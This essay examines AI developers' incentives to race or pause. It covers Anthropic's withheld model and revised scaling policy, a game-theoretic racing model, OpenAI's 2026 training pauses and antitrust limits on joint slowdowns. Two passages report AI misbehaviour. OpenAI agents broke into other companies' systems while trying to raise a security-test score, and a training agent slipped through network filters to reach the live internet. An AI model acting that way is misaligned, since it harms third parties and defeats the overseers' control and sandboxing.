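Withholding a finished model involves different tradeoffs from halting training. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release because it was so good at finding security holes. Anthropic instead gave access to around forty companies, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. It gave up sales of a model it had already paid to train, but its own researchers could still use the model. The restriction was imperfect, since an unauthorised group gained access through a contractor on the day of the announcement.

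Keeping a model from the public doesn't remove the risks of using it inside the company. Anthropic warned that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or into the training of future models when used internally (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). To reduce that risk, Anthropic would have to limit training or its own use of the model, which would also slow its research.

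There has been one test of how withdrawing models after release affects Anthropic's revenue. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it suspended both for everyone until 1 July. Its revenue still more than doubled that quarter. This is weak evidence that a withdrawal loses little revenue, because one of the models, Claude Fable 5, had been on sale for only three days and few customers can have come to depend on it.

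### A model of racing

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of why developers might neglect safety even though a disaster would hurt all of them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model. Each developer has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow development. The developer with the highest score wins, and avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level.

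If one developer wins safely, it gets a payoff of 1 and every other developer gets 1 − e, where e measures how much a developer minds losing. If there is a disaster, every developer gets 0.

Suppose the developers know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. The runner-up would then expect about s − Δ from winning, compared with (1 − e) × s from losing. To stay ahead, the leader has to keep its safety low enough that overtaking isn't worthwhile:

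s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, which means s ≤ Δ ÷ e.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. If losing is only half as bad, the leader can choose 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. The next table gives the average risk when each developer's capability is a random number between 0 and 1:

| Developers | Risk if losing is worth nothing (e = 1) | Risk if losing is worth half as much as winning (e = 0.5) |
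|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% |

These percentages are calculated from invented numbers and are not forecasts. In the model, risk rises with the number of developers and with how much they stand to lose by not coming first. Fixed commitments plausibly increase that loss. A developer with few obligations could come second and survive as a smaller business, but Anthropic would still owe its suppliers more than $100 billion a year. Shared ownership, such as Google's stake in Anthropic, slightly reduces the loss from coming second.

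The assumptions fit the AI industry only loosely. They include a single contest with one winner, but the lead in AI has changed hands several times. They also treat every precaution as slowing a developer down, although customers pay for models that behave reliably. Finally, they rule out binding promises between developers.

Later work changes some of these assumptions. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds, in which unsafe developers move faster and save the cost of precautions, but each risks a disaster of its own. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a race game. Players responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The players had much less at stake than a company does, but the result suggests that a developer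 may be most tempted to cut safety after losing its lead, which is also when fixed payments would be hardest to meet.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In the model, the firms can race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. A slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

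Armstrong and his colleagues had found instead that the danger grew as developers learned more about one another's capabilities. The number of rounds probably explains the difference. In a single contest, a developer that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety. If the race continues over several rounds, each developer can respond when it sees the other speed up, so both have more reason to keep to a slower pace.

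*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) may not be in a developer's own interest, because it increases the risk of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The paper disputes the common comparison of the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. The paper's argument is weaker for a company with several close rivals, because one company's restraint may not change what the others do.

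### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic made a commitment that could have required it to pause training even if its competitors did not. It wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic also reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them.

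Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy in stages. In October 2024 it replaced some numerical limits with qualitative ones, and SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, some with outside review, and safety goals that it calls non-binding. It also lists measures that it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

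Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training while competitors continued (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Anthropic argued that pausing alone would let the developers with the weakest protections take the lead. GovAI largely agreed, and preferred an honest policy to a promise nobody would keep. But it warned that companies that had copied Anthropic's original policy might now copy its retreat from that policy.

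Anthropic closed a $30 billion funding round twelve days before the new policy took effect. The round valued the company at $380 billion, up from less than $5 billion in 2023. The timing raises the suspicion that the valuation caused the change, but *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, which sets out these dates, concedes that they don't prove it.

The compute contracts are an even less likely cause. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had only about 12% of the obligations it reported in November 2026, and it signed its largest deals after it dropped the promise. It may already have expected to need such deals when it dropped the promise, and a company that might have to stop training would find them harder to finance. But Kaplan's reason would apply even to a developer with no debts, so the revision is better evidence of pressure from competitors than from creditors.

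Anthropic has since called for restraint across the industry. In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It acknowledged that one company could pause immediately, but thought this would mainly change which company was ahead. A wider pause would need rules for when it starts, when it ends and who decides. Compliance would be hard to check because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

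Anthropic had filed confidentially for its public offering three days earlier, and some observers suspected it of stirring up interest in its shares. A stronger criticism is that a promise to stop only when everyone else does requires nothing of Anthropic until the others agree, which may never happen. But the condition also has a purpose, since a pause by Anthropic alone could lead its customers to switch to less careful developers.

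In its S-1, Anthropic told investors that, as a public benefit corporation, it has to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, chooses most of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

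Anthropic's governance structure would make it hard for outside shareholders to force an end to a pause, though they could still sell their shares. It doesn't protect Anthropic from suppliers, who can demand payment whatever the board thinks about safety. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic used the S-1 to play down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and to make clear that it would not slow frontier AI development unilaterally.

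### OpenAI pauses training

OpenAI has larger losses than Anthropic, but it stopped some of its training twice in 2026. The first pause followed a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a security test. Altman called it the first breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested smaller ones.

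The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reported that Anthropic had argued days earlier that it did not need to pause because its own safeguards were working, and had cited a 186-page risk report.

The second pause began after an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot on the live internet on 20 September. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in OpenAI's network filters. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed this could not happen. OpenAI stopped the run, and then all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further. It resumed this work on 1 October.

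OpenAI had committed about $50 billion to compute for the year, or about $1.5 billion for eleven days. The compute left idle was worth at most that much, because the pause covered only the most capable models. The extra monitoring may cost more. If its 20% compute overhead applied to the whole budget, which is unlikely, it would cost OpenAI $10 billion a year.

OpenAI's example shows that a developer with huge contracts can still stop. By November OpenAI had more commitments relative to its sales than Anthropic did, yet only OpenAI had paused. But both of its pauses were short and followed security failures that could have led to lawsuits or new regulation, so stopping may have been cheaper than continuing. They are weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a pause meant losing customers for six months.

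A clearer test would be a developer delaying an important model for months because of evidence that only its own staff had seen, while its rivals kept going. The hold on OpenAI's largest training run is the closest example, but it followed an incident that outsiders already knew about.

### Why slowing down together is legally uncertain

More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI developers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a July 2026 statement called "Pacing the Frontier", Fortune (2026) reported. They asked the US government to help build the tools for a joint slowdown in AI development if one became necessary, and acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

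American antitrust law lets a company slow down on its own but forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. A safety motive may not be enough to justify such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings.

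On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for developers to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies agreed to slow progress and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the industry asking Congress for an exemption.

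The subscribers would have to prove that the companies had an agreement. Public support for an idea is weaker evidence of an agreement than a plan with dates and limits, and OpenAI paused later that month in response to its own security failure, not as a joint step with the other companies. The lawsuit could still discourage useful talks. An agreement to stop training above a certain size for six months would be easier to verify than a general promise of caution, but it would also look much more like an illegal restraint of trade.

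Amodei asked the government to mediate such discussions or at least to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or new law to start work. OpenAI has since said it will develop voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support". Amodei and Altman may partly have different activities in mind. Companies can probably compare testing methods, as Altman's approach requires, with little legal risk, but limits on the pace of development are much harder to defend without the protection Amodei wanted.

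Amodei's waiver had little political support. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may improve safety inside each company, but it does not permit them to agree on a slower pace.

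Even during a lawful joint pause, Anthropic would have to pay its compute bills. Its sales would probably grow more slowly, though it would not lose customers to a rival's newer model. To sustain a pause of a year or more, Anthropic would need a large cash reserve or suppliers willing to defer payment.
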